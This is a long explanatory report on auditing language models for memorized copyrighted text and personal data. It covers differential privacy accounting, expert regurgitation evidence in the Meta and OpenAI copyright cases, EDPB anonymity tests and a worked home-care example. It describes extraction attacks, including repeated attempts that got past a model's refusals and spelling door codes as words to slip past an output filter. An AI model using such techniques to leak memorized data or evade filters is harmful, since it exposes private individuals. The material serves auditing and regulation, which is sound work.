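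Cohen's alternative protects users who do nothing to cause copying. He imagines a clean room where the user has a model trained without the copyrighted work or anything derived from it. If the user would be very unlikely to copy the work there, the guarantee is that they are also unlikely to copy it with the real model. Differential privacy provides this guarantee only if the developer deduplicates the training data so thoroughly that each copyrighted work reaches the model through at most one record. For a popular novel, this would mean finding quotations, translations and fan fiction as well as pirated copies. Cohen accepts that this is unrealistic for the huge datasets used to train general-purpose models, but thinks it may be practical in smaller settings.

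### Where a stated ε can mislead

Critics often object that the ε used in practice is too large to mean much. At ε = 8, an outcome can become almost 3,000 times as likely. That still protects a random ten-digit number but gives almost no assurance about a diagnosis, as the table above shows. Models tend to leak less in tests than the formula allows. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which training at ε = 8 or 16 stopped extraction attacks. In the study by Noor and colleagues, 50 copies at ε = 5 amount to a formal ε of 250, which guarantees nothing, yet the attacker recovered no identifiers. But where the formula guarantees nothing, the evidence is again a test that found no leak, with the weaknesses of any such test.

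A stated ε may also cover only part of the data. A company can take a model trained without differential privacy, fine-tune it with differential privacy on customer records and call the result private. The guarantee then doesn't cover the original training data, and *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security. The VaultGemma model's own guarantee has a small gap, because Google built the tokenizer without differential privacy.

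The guarantee also depends on correct code. The privacy accountant's calculation is based on a particular kind of random sampling, in which batch sizes vary. Google's team began with uniform batches, which are simpler to load, and had to switch methods to get the best guarantee. A developer who reports the accountant's figure may be claiming protection that the model lacks if the code samples batches differently or clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient.

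Results from Marek and colleagues show why differential privacy claims need checking. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B with differential privacy on several datasets and tested whether they could identify the records used in training. At ε = 8, their strongest membership test reached an average AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.78 on data similar to the model's original training data and 0.73 on unfamiliar data. Both scores are within what ε = 8 allows. But at ε = 0.1 the same test averaged 0.64 and 0.61, while the definition allows no more than about 0.53 if δ is small. If those scores are accurate, either the training code did not deliver the stated ε or the test treated training records and other records differently for some reason besides their use in training. A simpler membership test scored about 0.5 on the same models, so a problem with the stronger test is plausible.

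Developers can reduce the risk of such errors by using shared software. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes an open library with components for clipping, noise, batch selection, accounting and auditing, some of which Google used for VaultGemma. If the canaries are hard enough to guess, an audit with them can show that a claimed ε is false, but it cannot show that the claim is true. An auditor therefore also has to read the training code and check how it drew the batches.

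## How have courts treated length limits and regurgitation rates?

Judges see rival expert reports on what a model will output, but rarely a formal privacy guarantee or the developer's training code. In US copyright cases, these reports mostly concern fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors, and the most important is whether the copying harms the market for the original. If a chatbot outputs long passages of a novel, some people will read those instead of buying the book. A developer can answer that the model never outputs more than a few words of any book, or that it rarely copies.

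### Fifty words in *Kadrey v. Meta*

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models, and Meta made an argument based on length. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from pirate libraries to use as training data. It did not dispute that this was copying, but argued that it was fair use. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on fair use.

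Meta's expert used prompts meant to force regurgitation and could not get any Llama model to output more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got the Llama model most prone to regurgitation to output 50 tokens in 60 percent of her tests, but she also testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Judge Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books.

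This evidence helped Meta on three of the four factors. The authors said that Llama merely repackaged their work, but Chhabria answered that a 50-word excerpt did not amount to a repackaged book. He thought it mattered little that Meta had copied whole books, because Llama reproduced so little of them. He also rejected the claim that Llama's output could replace the books in the market. For comparison, he cited *Google Books*, where an appeals court found no significant harm even though users could see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16 percent of a book.

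The 50-word figure depends on how the experts counted tokens. Chhabria defined tokens as words and punctuation marks and later wrote "50 words". If the experts counted the model's own tokens, 50 of them would come to only about 25 words.

By the usual prefix-suffix standard in research, the authors' expert succeeded in 60 percent of her tests, yet the same result passes a rule that forbids *more than* 50 tokens. The opinion omits how she chose passages and how much output she requested. The choice of passages matters because succeeding in 60 percent of tests does not mean that 60 percent of a book can be extracted. We also need the output length, since a test that checks only the next 50 tokens cannot detect a longer run.

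Chhabria's ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued, and in his view they had made the wrong arguments. He thought they would have done better to show that Llama could flood the market with competing books, a claim that does not require the model to copy any sentence. A developer could therefore meet any length limit and still lose a copyright case. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's official summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Llama regurgitated no works at all, which omits some of the detail in the court's finding.

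### The *Harry Potter* result

The study of open-weight models described earlier found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. This is compatible with the ruling's finding, because the books, models and methods all differ.

The plaintiffs included Richard Kadrey but not J. K. Rowling, and the same study could extract almost nothing of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from any model. Chhabria discussed Llama 1 to 3 but did not name the version that the plaintiffs' expert found most prone to regurgitation, so it is unclear whether anyone in the case tested Llama 3.1.

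The coverage score also adds up separate 50-token answers, so a model could score 100 percent even if no recorded run exceeded 50 tokens. The researchers used a separate test to recover the whole book in one run.

The *Google Books* court warned that a tool revealing one coherent block of 16 percent of a book "would raise a very different question". Llama 3.1 70B output almost all of *Harry Potter* in order, so a judge hearing a case about that novel would have to weigh very different evidence.

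### Counting copies in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has argued mainly about how often its models regurgitate text. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in New York now handles that case together with suits by other publishers and by book authors. The parties in the *Times* case asked the judge on 4 September 2026 to rule in their favour ahead of a possible trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The numbers in the table come from OpenAI's two briefs, one on news and one on books. Adversarial prompts are meant to make a model copy text.

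| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News: OpenAI's expert searches user conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim cases (0.00012%) |
| News: plaintiffs' experts search user conversations | Not stated with the results | 0.000002% to 0.00011%, depending on the plaintiff |
| News: OpenAI's expert asks about random works | 710 works, over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| News: OpenAI's expert uses adversarial prompts | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | On average 2.3% of a work's content |
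| News: plaintiffs' experts use adversarial prompts | Over 250 million prompts | Partial copies of under 2.6% of the works, with under 4.4% of each recovered on average |
| Books: OpenAI's expert searches user conversations | 20 million conversations | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim cases (0.00007%) |
| Books: authors' side searches user conversations | 108 million conversations | 31 cases (0.00003%) |
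| Books: authors' expert uses adversarial prompts | Over 5.3 million prompts | Longest run 1,899 words, from *A Game of Thrones* |

OpenAI argues in its news brief, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that people do not use ChatGPT to read old articles. It adds that the plaintiffs' experts needed non-public models and settings that the consumer product does not offer, and that even then they recovered a smaller share of each work than the 16 percent in *Google Books*.

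These percentages are hard to compare because OpenAI gives no minimum match length alongside them. The longest matches in two of the news analyses were 29 and 43 words, so the minimums used there must have been no higher than those lengths. In the book search, 12 of the 14 matches had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

The denominators differ too. One case in 20 million conversations is 0.000005 percent, so the lowest figure, 0.000002 percent for the *Intercept*, must come from a larger total, perhaps of separate outputs or of more conversations. The rate also depends on how much a plaintiff has published, since a century of newspaper articles has more chances of a match than a small magazine's archive.

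Most of the conversations in the denominator of each of these rates had nothing to do with the plaintiffs. A request for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet is counted, but it could hardly have produced a *Times* article. The adversarial tests do not have this problem, and small percentages there can still mean a lot of text. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If the tests covered that many, 2.6 percent would be about 280,000 articles.

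The 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones* exceed every length limit under discussion. In its book brief, OpenAI (2026) points out that the passage is 0.62 percent of the novel, but it does not claim to meet a length limit.

The conversation searches measure what ChatGPT outputs with its protections in place, not what the models have memorized. OpenAI says it removes duplicates from its training data and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also checks outputs against a Bloom filter of passages that proved easy to regurgitate in its own tests.

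A low regurgitation rate also does not excuse any single copy. OpenAI accepts in a footnote to the news brief that a claim about a particular output would need its own infringement analysis. The authors' main case does not depend on outputs. According to the Authors Guild, they ask the court in their motion to find that pirating the books and copying them for training infringed copyright.

### Missing and altered conversations

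The plaintiffs dispute the sample behind the 24 cases. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had offered to identify potentially relevant conversations by methods that included searching for shared runs of words. The court did not limit the plaintiffs to that, and in January 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over all 20 million anonymized conversations, according to Berg's *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (2026). In March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million from before it introduced its regurgitation filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two sets total 108 million, the number that the authors' side searched.

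In July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI over the sample. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, replaced millions of those the plaintiffs had requested, and blacked out so much of the rest that it became unusable. They also allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its data for their articles, when it had already done so. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample for any purpose and to treat substantial and systematic regurgitation as established. OpenAI has said that its limits on sharing conversations protect users, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*.

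With 24 cases, ordinary sampling error puts the expected number for a sample of that size between about 15 and 36. Bias from the lost conversations could be a far larger source of error. The rate would hardly change if OpenAI lost conversations at random, but if requests for articles were more common in the lost conversations, the true rate could be many times higher and could not be calculated from the conversations that remain.

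In March, Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists developments up to 30 October 2026 and includes no ruling on the July motion or on summary judgment. The list favours the company's victories, including an order of 6 October, after which the plaintiffs withdrew a key study because their lawyers had not disclosed paying for it.

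### Song lyrics and the question of a copy in the weights

Two European rulings from November 2025 concern the model itself. In a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, a regional court in Munich found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics and that reproducing the lyrics in its answers infringed copyright. An English court found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of the Getty Images photographs at issue. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research, and the English court on expert testimony.

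A length limit works poorly for lyrics. A 25-word chorus is roughly 50 tokens, so a model could recite the best-known part of a song and still pass the test. European copyright law has no fixed minimum length. In its 2009 *Infopaq* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that copying 11 words of a newspaper article can count as reproducing part of it, if those words express the author's own intellectual creation. The Munich ruling does not bind Germany's higher courts, which could set a different standard.

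American courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Lemley discloses that he formerly represented the defendants in *Kadrey* and other cases the article discusses.

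By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B very probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book but not of *Sandman Slim*. Cases between these two are harder to decide. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals, after which it reproduced almost a whole novel. A court could reasonably call that extraction easy or difficult.

The standard would also make a model's legal status depend on how skilled other people are at extracting text from it. If somebody published an easy way to extract a book that had resisted earlier attempts, the same weights could then count as a copy. Having passed an extraction test in good faith would not protect the developer.

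### Ordinary use and worst-case extraction

Developers have relied on worst-case tests or ordinary use, depending on which helped their case. Meta cited a worst-case test because its model regurgitated little even with prompts designed to force regurgitation. OpenAI relies on ordinary conversations and describes the plaintiffs' attempts to force regurgitation through prompts as extreme.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument on market harm. A publisher loses readers through what people actually do with ChatGPT, and few would send thousands of prompts to reassemble part of an old article. But conversations record only what users tried with the product as it was at the time. Users may change their habits, and a company may weaken a filter or release the weights. Finding out whether the weights hold a copy also takes a determined attempt at extraction, since ordinary users would seldom get the model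 to reproduce even a fully memorized book.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* that the result of a worst-case test is not always an upper limit on ordinary copying, which limits what such a test can settle. They tested three open models whose full training data they could search, so they could check every output against all of it. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of training documents, as in a prefix-suffix test, and compared the results with those from four gentler inputs: everyday sentences, sentences close in subject to the training data, a single common word, and no prompt at all. They generated 10,000 outputs in each setting.

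Everyday sentences led to a match of at least 50 tokens in 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs, and sentences closer to the training data in 1.4 to 2.8 percent. True openings did so in 9.0 to 13.6 percent. With no prompt, however, OLMo 3 32B copied at least 50 tokens in 41.4 percent of its outputs, against 9.0 percent when it had true openings to continue. Barmina and colleagues express such a comparison as a score:

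score = rate without an attack ÷ (rate without an attack + rate under attack)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. OLMo 3 with no prompt scores 0.82 (41.4 ÷ 50.4), so an auditor who ran only the attack would have underestimated how much the model copies without being asked.

Most of the text copied without a prompt was harmless, such as licences, computer code and templates. But Comma, a smaller model, also copied long passages that appear only once in its training data. It did so slightly more often with no prompt (6.6 percent of outputs) than when given true openings (5.1 percent).

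The rates for everyday sentences are thousands of times higher than OpenAI's 0.00012 percent, but Barmina and colleagues counted matches with any training text, while OpenAI's expert looked only for the plaintiffs' works. The models Barmina and colleagues tested also had no chat training or output filter, and their test sentences are not a sample of real users' questions. They stress that their method is not an audit tool and that a low score does not show that any particular document is safe.

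### A rare leak about one person

A newspaper's loss from regurgitation grows with the number of readers who get its articles free, from almost nothing for one reader of an old article to possibly a great deal for a million. The regurgitation rate over all conversations is a sensible starting point for estimating that loss.

For one person's secret, the same rate combines two very different numbers:

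rate = share of conversations that ask for the secret × chance that the model reveals it when asked

Suppose that one conversation in 20 million comes from a neighbour who wants Marta Lindqvist's door code, and that the model gives the right code 60 percent of the time. The regurgitation rate is then 0.000003 percent, one fortieth of the figure OpenAI reports for news articles. The rate is low because few people want her code, but Lindqvist is still badly exposed, since the one person who asked will probably get in.

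Searching user conversations is also a poor way to find such leaks. The *Times* first requested 1.4 billion conversations. If a model revealed someone's secret in ten of them, a random sample of 20 million would have about a 13 percent chance of including even one of the ten. The experts in the OpenAI cases could at least search for known articles and books, but nobody has a list of every secret in the training data. OpenAI also masked personal information in the 20 million conversations before handing them over, so if a conversation leaked a phone number, an expert reading it could find the number blacked out.

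## What evidence should a regulator demand from a developer?

A regulator cannot tell from a regurgitation rate averaged over millions of conversations whether a model exposes Marta Lindqvist's door code, and European data protection law protects her as an individual. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person whom someone could identify by means that people are reasonably likely to use. Other information is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. A developer who shows that a model is anonymous can therefore run, sell or publish it without the duties that come with personal data, although the GDPR still covers the training.

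### The European test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB, the body of EU data protection authorities, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, requires an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant.

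Both of the EDPB's conditions must hold "for any data subject", meaning every person whose data the developer used. A model that reveals one patient's diagnosis fails, however low its average extraction rate. A 50-token limit is a poor way to check this because it measures the length of a copied passage, while the EDPB asks how likely anyone is to obtain a person's data.

What counts as reasonable means depends on how the developer releases the model. Authorities should consider what else an attacker might know, the time and money an attack would take, and both current and foreseeable technology. They may demand more resistance from a public model than from one that only a company's employees can use. They should also consider direct access to the model, even if the developer has added protections to the service around it. Some models fail by design, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings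 to imitate their voice.

The developer has to supply the proof. Ideally, its documents cover the source of each dataset, the measures taken at every stage, the amount of training data relative to the model's size, and who tested the model, when and how, and what they found. If an authority cannot confirm from these documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of supervising AI, includes a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls.

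The EDPB also lists attacks that a developer might test, including membership inference, regurgitation and reconstruction of training data. It warns that passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested, and that no single item on its list is conclusive. It does not specify how many passages to test or what rate is permitted.

### With and without one person's records

The EDPB's draft Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation, adopted in July 2026, come closer to describing a test. They remain a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, and Brännvall and colleagues still treated the text as a consultation version in November. The EDPB (2026) reported in September 2026 on a different consultation that had closed in October 2025, and at that pace the final guidelines would appear in autumn 2027. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on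 Anonymisation* (2026), they would replace a 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques.

Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if it meets three criteria. No Record Isolation means no combination of details is unique to one person. No Linkage means nobody can match a record to the same person's record elsewhere. No Inference, the most relevant to language models, means nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis before anyone can call it anonymous.

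A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data under assessment, and could not have come from general knowledge. For example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour might infer that Connor likes green. That conclusion is about Connor, but it comes from general knowledge, so the statement that green is popular is still anonymous.

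It is hard to trace where a language model's conclusion came from, so the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the model, one trained with the person's records and one without. If only the first version supports the conclusion, it depends on that person's data. Research on memorization uses the same counterfactual comparison. For example, a model violates No Inference if it gives Lindqvist's door code only when her message was in the training data. Guessing that a retired miner has lung disease is not a violation if the model would make the same guess without the miner's records.

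Under the draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, not just on average. An attack can succeed even if it works against a single person, but the attacker must be confident enough in the result to act on it. In the EDPB's example, an attack infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation and gets one right, but it does not violate the criterion because the attacker cannot tell which one. An attack that infers door codes is different, because a burglar can try the codes to find out which ones work.

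The EDPB warns against relying on a developer's claim that nobody would bother to attack its model, because motive is hard to assess and can change. It does not treat a ban in the terms of use as equivalent to a legal one, and even a legal ban may not count if there is evidence that attackers ignore it. High costs are also becoming a weaker argument, since the EDPB expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster.

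Anonymity can also depend on who holds the data. The same model may be anonymous for a company that cannot identify anyone from it but personal data for the hospital that trained it. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to consider everyone who might download them.

The draft requires developers to document their tests, but Brännvall and colleagues point out that it does not explain how to design a test or how much its result proves.

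### Other rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Act deals with memorized output mainly through copyright. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds a commitment to proportionate technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright by reproducing protected training content. The code sets no token limit or permitted rate, so a regulator could not tell from the code alone whether a 50-token filter was a sufficient safeguard.

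For high-risk systems, the Act requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer sets in advance. This rule concerns system performance, though Brännvall and colleagues suggest applying the same principle to privacy tests. The European Health Data Space regulation is stricter about what may leave a secure environment. The bodies that grant access to health data must review downloads so that researchers take out only non-personal data, and they would presumably have to apply that rule to a trained model. Findata's questionnaire in Finland already serves a similar purpose.

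In Britain, the Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative models on 8 October 2026. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds them broadly in line with the EDPB's, with differences in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of especially sensitive data. British guidance on anonymisation also calls for a "motivated intruder" test, in which a reasonably competent person with access to public resources tries to identify someone.

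US federal law has no general equivalent. According to *LLMs Are Not Databases*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, federal privacy statutes regulate particular organisations and uses of data. The health privacy law HIPAA, for instance, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their business associates. A hospital that discloses patient data through a model could therefore violate HIPAA, while a company that trains a general-purpose model on web text usually falls outside it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks government agencies that remove identities from data to document that they validated their tests for that purpose, but Brännvall and colleagues note that it does not explain how.

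### Ten items for an evidence file

No authority has published a complete list of evidence for language models. The table lists evidence that a regulator could request. Requirements marked "Inference" follow from published extraction experiments, but no authority or research group cited here has proposed them.

| Item | What it supports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and attackers | Which release, users and attackers the rest of the file covers | EDPB opinion |
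| Data inventory and duplicate counts | Whose data the developer used and how often each secret appears | EDPB opinion for sources; inference for counting secrets |
| Training record and privacy accounting | An upper limit on leakage, if the developer used differential privacy | EDPB opinion; Brännvall and colleagues |
| Canary tests | How much leakage the attacks can detect | Brännvall and colleagues |
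| Extraction results by record | How easily specific text comes out, and after how many queries | Brännvall and colleagues for the most exposed records; inference for a range of query budgets |
| Altered text and short secrets | Whether the model leaks in ways that a length limit misses | Inference |
| Baselines | Whether an output depends on a person's record | EDPB draft guidelines |
| Confidence bounds | How much leakage a clean result leaves possible | Brännvall and colleagues |
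| Separate tests of weights and filters | What protection remains if a filter fails or the weights get out | EDPB opinion for direct access; inference for testing both |
| Triggers for retesting | When the results stop being valid | EDPB draft guidelines; Brännvall and colleagues |

#### Attackers, data and training

The developer should state exactly what it will release and who might attack it. An auditor can compare its list of attackers with the EDPB's, which includes rogue employees, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. Leaving out people who know the victim can make a model look much safer than it is. In the medical notes study by Ronaghi and colleagues, an attacker who knew the details of a patient's last appointment did far better than one who knew only public facts.

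The inventory lists every data source and what the developer removed from each. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, recommend this kind of mapping and filtering out some categories of data. An auditor can check the inventory by choosing people at random from the raw data and counting every record that mentions them or their secrets. Counting duplicate documents is not enough, since a phone number can appear in 40 emails that otherwise have nothing in common. A low count also does not mean a secret is safe, as the German hospital letters showed.

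The training record covers the model's size, the amount of data and any protective measures. Brännvall and colleagues conclude that these facts can show that a release is probably unsafe, but not that it is safe. For example, a classifier that does much better on its training data than on new data certainly leaks, but one that does equally well on both may still leak a few records.

Differential privacy gives firmer evidence if an auditor can read the training code and recompute the total privacy loss, ε. The regulator still has to decide which ε is acceptable, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set one. NIST's loose guidance is that an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and values below 1 are reasonable. Many organisations use values between 1 and 20, and NIST warns that those near the top of that range do not always protect people meaningfully.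 Even a small ε can give a person weak protection if it applies to each document and the person appears in many.

#### Attacks and comparisons

Canaries show whether the developer's attacks can find a leak that is known to exist. The auditor should write them and choose at random which ones go into training, so that the developer cannot give them special treatment. They should look like the secrets at stake, so a hospital's model might be tested with artificial medical notes.

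The developer should report the probability of extracting each tested record and list the worst cases. The auditor can rerun a random part of the test on a stored copy of the weights. For a hosted service, the test's query budget should reflect the number of queries that many accounts could send together.

No authority specifically asks for tests of altered text and short secrets, but evidence that leaves them out would miss most of the leaks that harm individuals. The auditor should choose the types of secret to test, such as diagnoses, passwords and salaries, and count any answer that reveals one as a leak, whatever its wording or language. These tests cover only the types that somebody thought to include. If a second model grades the answers, a person should check a sample of its grades, because it will make mistakes.

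Baselines need similar records that the model did not see, preferably ones set aside at random before training. Records that an auditor collects afterwards may differ from the training data in ways unrelated to memorization. Brännvall and colleagues cite a study of eight published test collections in which an attack that did not use the model did better than the attacks under evaluation. Such an attack might identify the newer records because they mention later events.

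Every result needs confidence bounds, and the regulator should decide in advance how to use them. Under international banking rules, supervisors count how often a bank's risk model fails in 250 observations and sort the result into three zones, because no single cut-off reliably separates good models from bad ones. A bank in the middle zone should get the chance to provide more information before the supervisor acts. A privacy regulator could likewise pass a model if the upper bound on leakage is below the limit, fail it if the lower bound is above it, and otherwise ask for more tests.

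The reliability of a membership test's flags also depends on what share of the records an attacker tests were in the training data. Suppose a test flags 5 percent of training records and 0.1 percent of other records. If half of the tested records were in the training data, 98 percent of the flags are correct, but if only 1 in 1,000 was, fewer than 5 percent are. Brännvall and colleagues recommend reporting results for several such shares, because an audit that uses equal numbers of training and other records can greatly overstate how reliable a flag would be for an outsider.

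#### Filters, weights and later changes

The EDPB notes that output measures such as filters may lower the risk from queries without reducing the risk of direct extraction. An auditor should therefore test both the weights alone and the complete service. A clean result for the service is not evidence that the weights would be safe to release later. While the service remains the only way to access the model, a poor result for the weights may overstate the risk to people.

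The file should also state when its results expire, such as after a new attack, a new model version, a change in who can use the model, or a data breach that gives attackers more information. The EDPB says that data becomes personal again if the risk of identification is no longer insignificant. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, Brännvall and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin before release by testing against a stronger attacker than the developer expects. That margin may still not cover a new and better attack.

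### Working a home-care model through the file

Suppose a home-care company has 400,000 visit notes on 20,000 clients, an average of 20 per client. It fine-tunes an open model on them to draft care plans and wants to publish the weights for other care providers. The file therefore has to cover anyone who might download the model, including a burglar who knows a client's name and address. The inventory shows that staff usually copy a client's door code into every note, so removing duplicate notes would still leave about 20 copies of each code.

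Before training, an auditor writes 20 notes for each of 400 invented clients, with random four-digit door codes. The auditor then adds the notes for 200 randomly chosen clients to the training data and holds back the rest.

The length test comes first because it takes little compute. Given the first 50 tokens of 10,000 random notes, the model completes the next 50 exactly in 400 cases. The auditor then gives the same openings to a comparison model trained without those clients' notes, and it also completes 380 of the 400. Those 380 are template paragraphs, while the other 20 describe individual clients. The model therefore fails before anyone runs the tests that need more compute. A length limit works well as a screen here because a long match that the comparison model doesn't reproduce is strong evidence of a leak.

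The company trains a second version for fewer steps and removes near-duplicate paragraphs. All of this version's 50-token matches are template text, so a regulator who relied on the length limit and the comparison would pass the model.

The auditor then tests the short secrets by giving the second model each invented client's name and address and asking for the door code. The model gets the code right on the first attempt for 46 of the 200 clients in its training data and for none of the 200 held back. A random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. The 95 percent confidence interval for the leak rate is about 18 to 29 percent. If real clients' codes leak at the same rate, roughly 3,500 to 5,900 people are exposed.

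The company adds a filter that blocks four-digit numbers, and the auditor recovers no codes. When the auditor asks for the digits as words, they recover 41 of the 46 codes. The filter also would not stop someone who had the weights.

For the third version, the company uses an automatic tool to remove door codes from the notes. It also trains with differential privacy, treating all of a client's notes as one unit. It chooses ε = 8 because the care plans were unusable at ε = 2. The auditor now recovers none of the 200 codes and finds no difference in how well the model guesses diagnoses for clients in the training data and for clients held back from it.

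The third version is much better, but it does not meet the EDPB's test. Extracting no codes from 200 invented clients is compatible with a leak rate of up to 1.5 percent, or 300 real clients. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 invented clients, which is more than the number of real ones. The privacy guarantee is too weak to make up for the small sample, because ε = 8 only caps the chance of guessing a code the tool missed in one attempt at about 30 percent.

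A regulator could reasonably refuse to treat the published weights as anonymous. The company could instead offer the model as a hosted service to care providers it has vetted, log their queries and treat the model as personal data under the GDPR. If a client later asked the company to erase her notes and it retrained the model, the new version would need its own tests, because removing some records can make others easier to identify.

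### Who chooses and runs the tests

In this example, the auditor wrote the canaries and chose the attacks. If the company had done so, it could have stopped after the length test. Brännvall and colleagues quote researchers on regulatory testing who see an evident conflict of interest when a provider helps decide which evidence it produces, since it can make an assessment look good by leaving things out. A developer can also make an assessment look good by running many tests and reporting only the best result. Suppose a model leaks and each of five independent tests has a 30 percent chance of missing the leak. The chance that at least one test misses it, giving the developer a clean result to report, is 83 percent.

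A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum set of tests and having the developer register the attacks, measures and pass marks before testing begins. The regulator then takes on some responsibility for the choice of tests, which may make it cautious. On auditors' independence, US guidance for banks calls for an "effective challenge" to a bank's models from people independent enough to be objective.

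Regulatory sandboxes are a natural place to try this. In a sandbox, a developer builds or tests a system under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have agreed on. Every EU member state must have an AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The minimum contents of a plan, set by rules adopted in November 2026, do not include test methods or thresholds, so an authority that wants them has to ask for them.

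Auditors also need the training data before the developer deletes it, because afterwards nobody can repeat the comparison with and without a person's records. The EDPB then lets the developer argue that a conclusion could have come from general knowledge, but that argument is weaker evidence. Because the GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data, developers should plan the tests before training and run them before deletion. An auditor can work inside the developer's secure environment so that the records never leave it.

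The tests can take a lot of computation, mainly because strong membership attacks need reference models. Cutting back on these models can hide a leak. In the audit toolkit from Melis and colleagues, an attack on an image classifier that used reference models trained with and without each test record gave a lower bound of 2.37 on the effective ε. A version that needed less computation, using only models trained without the record, gave a lower bound of 1.11. Brännvall and colleagues report that, on another image benchmark, one attack identified 12.9 percent of training records with 64 reference models, but 9.2 or 2.7 percent with eight, depending on a statistical setting.

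A regulator can limit the burden by assessing releases in stages, as Brännvall and colleagues suggest. A length test should come first, as long as passing it does not end the assessment. Regulators could ask a company that trains on medical notes for the full file, and a company that fine-tunes on its own published manuals for a shorter one.

An extraction test that succeeds produces someone's personal data, so the test falls under the GDPR and needs a legal basis. The EDPB presumes that anonymisation shares the legal basis of the earlier processing if it belongs to the same activity and serves the same purposes. Brännvall and colleagues read this as covering attack tests before release. It is less clear that the presumption would cover an outside researcher who attacks a published model. The AI Act lets developers reuse some personal data for testing in a sandbox, under strict conditions,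 but it is unclear whether that includes testing for anonymity. Auditors can reduce the problem by using invented people where possible and recording only whether an answer matched.

### The objection that models are not databases

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) rejects the premise behind much of this file, arguing that regulators wrongly treat language models as databases that store personal records. It says that a model's weights encode probabilities of word sequences and that nobody can look up a person in them. ICLE therefore argues that the law should apply when a model discloses information in its output, as US federal statutes generally do. It fears that regulating the weights would discourage useful technology in order to prevent rare harms.

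ICLE bases its claim that leaks are rare on extraction studies. In recent evaluations, large models reproduced about 1 to 4 percent of test passages, mostly repeated or predictable text. ICLE adds that the people most at risk tend to be public figures, academics and others with a lot of information online, and that a model is unlikely to repeat a private person's details unless they appear in many places. Models also invent plausible facts about people, and ICLE argues that treating these inventions as leaks would penalize developers for data they never used.

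The last point is right, and it is the reason for the baselines. The EDPB's comparison with and without a person's records also excludes conclusions that a model could reach from general knowledge. The figures meant to show that extraction is rare are weaker. ICLE gives a rate of about 0.1 percent for Carlini and colleagues' 2020 study of GPT-2, dividing the 604 confirmed extractions by all 600,000 outputs. But they checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so the rate assumes that none of the others contained memorized text.

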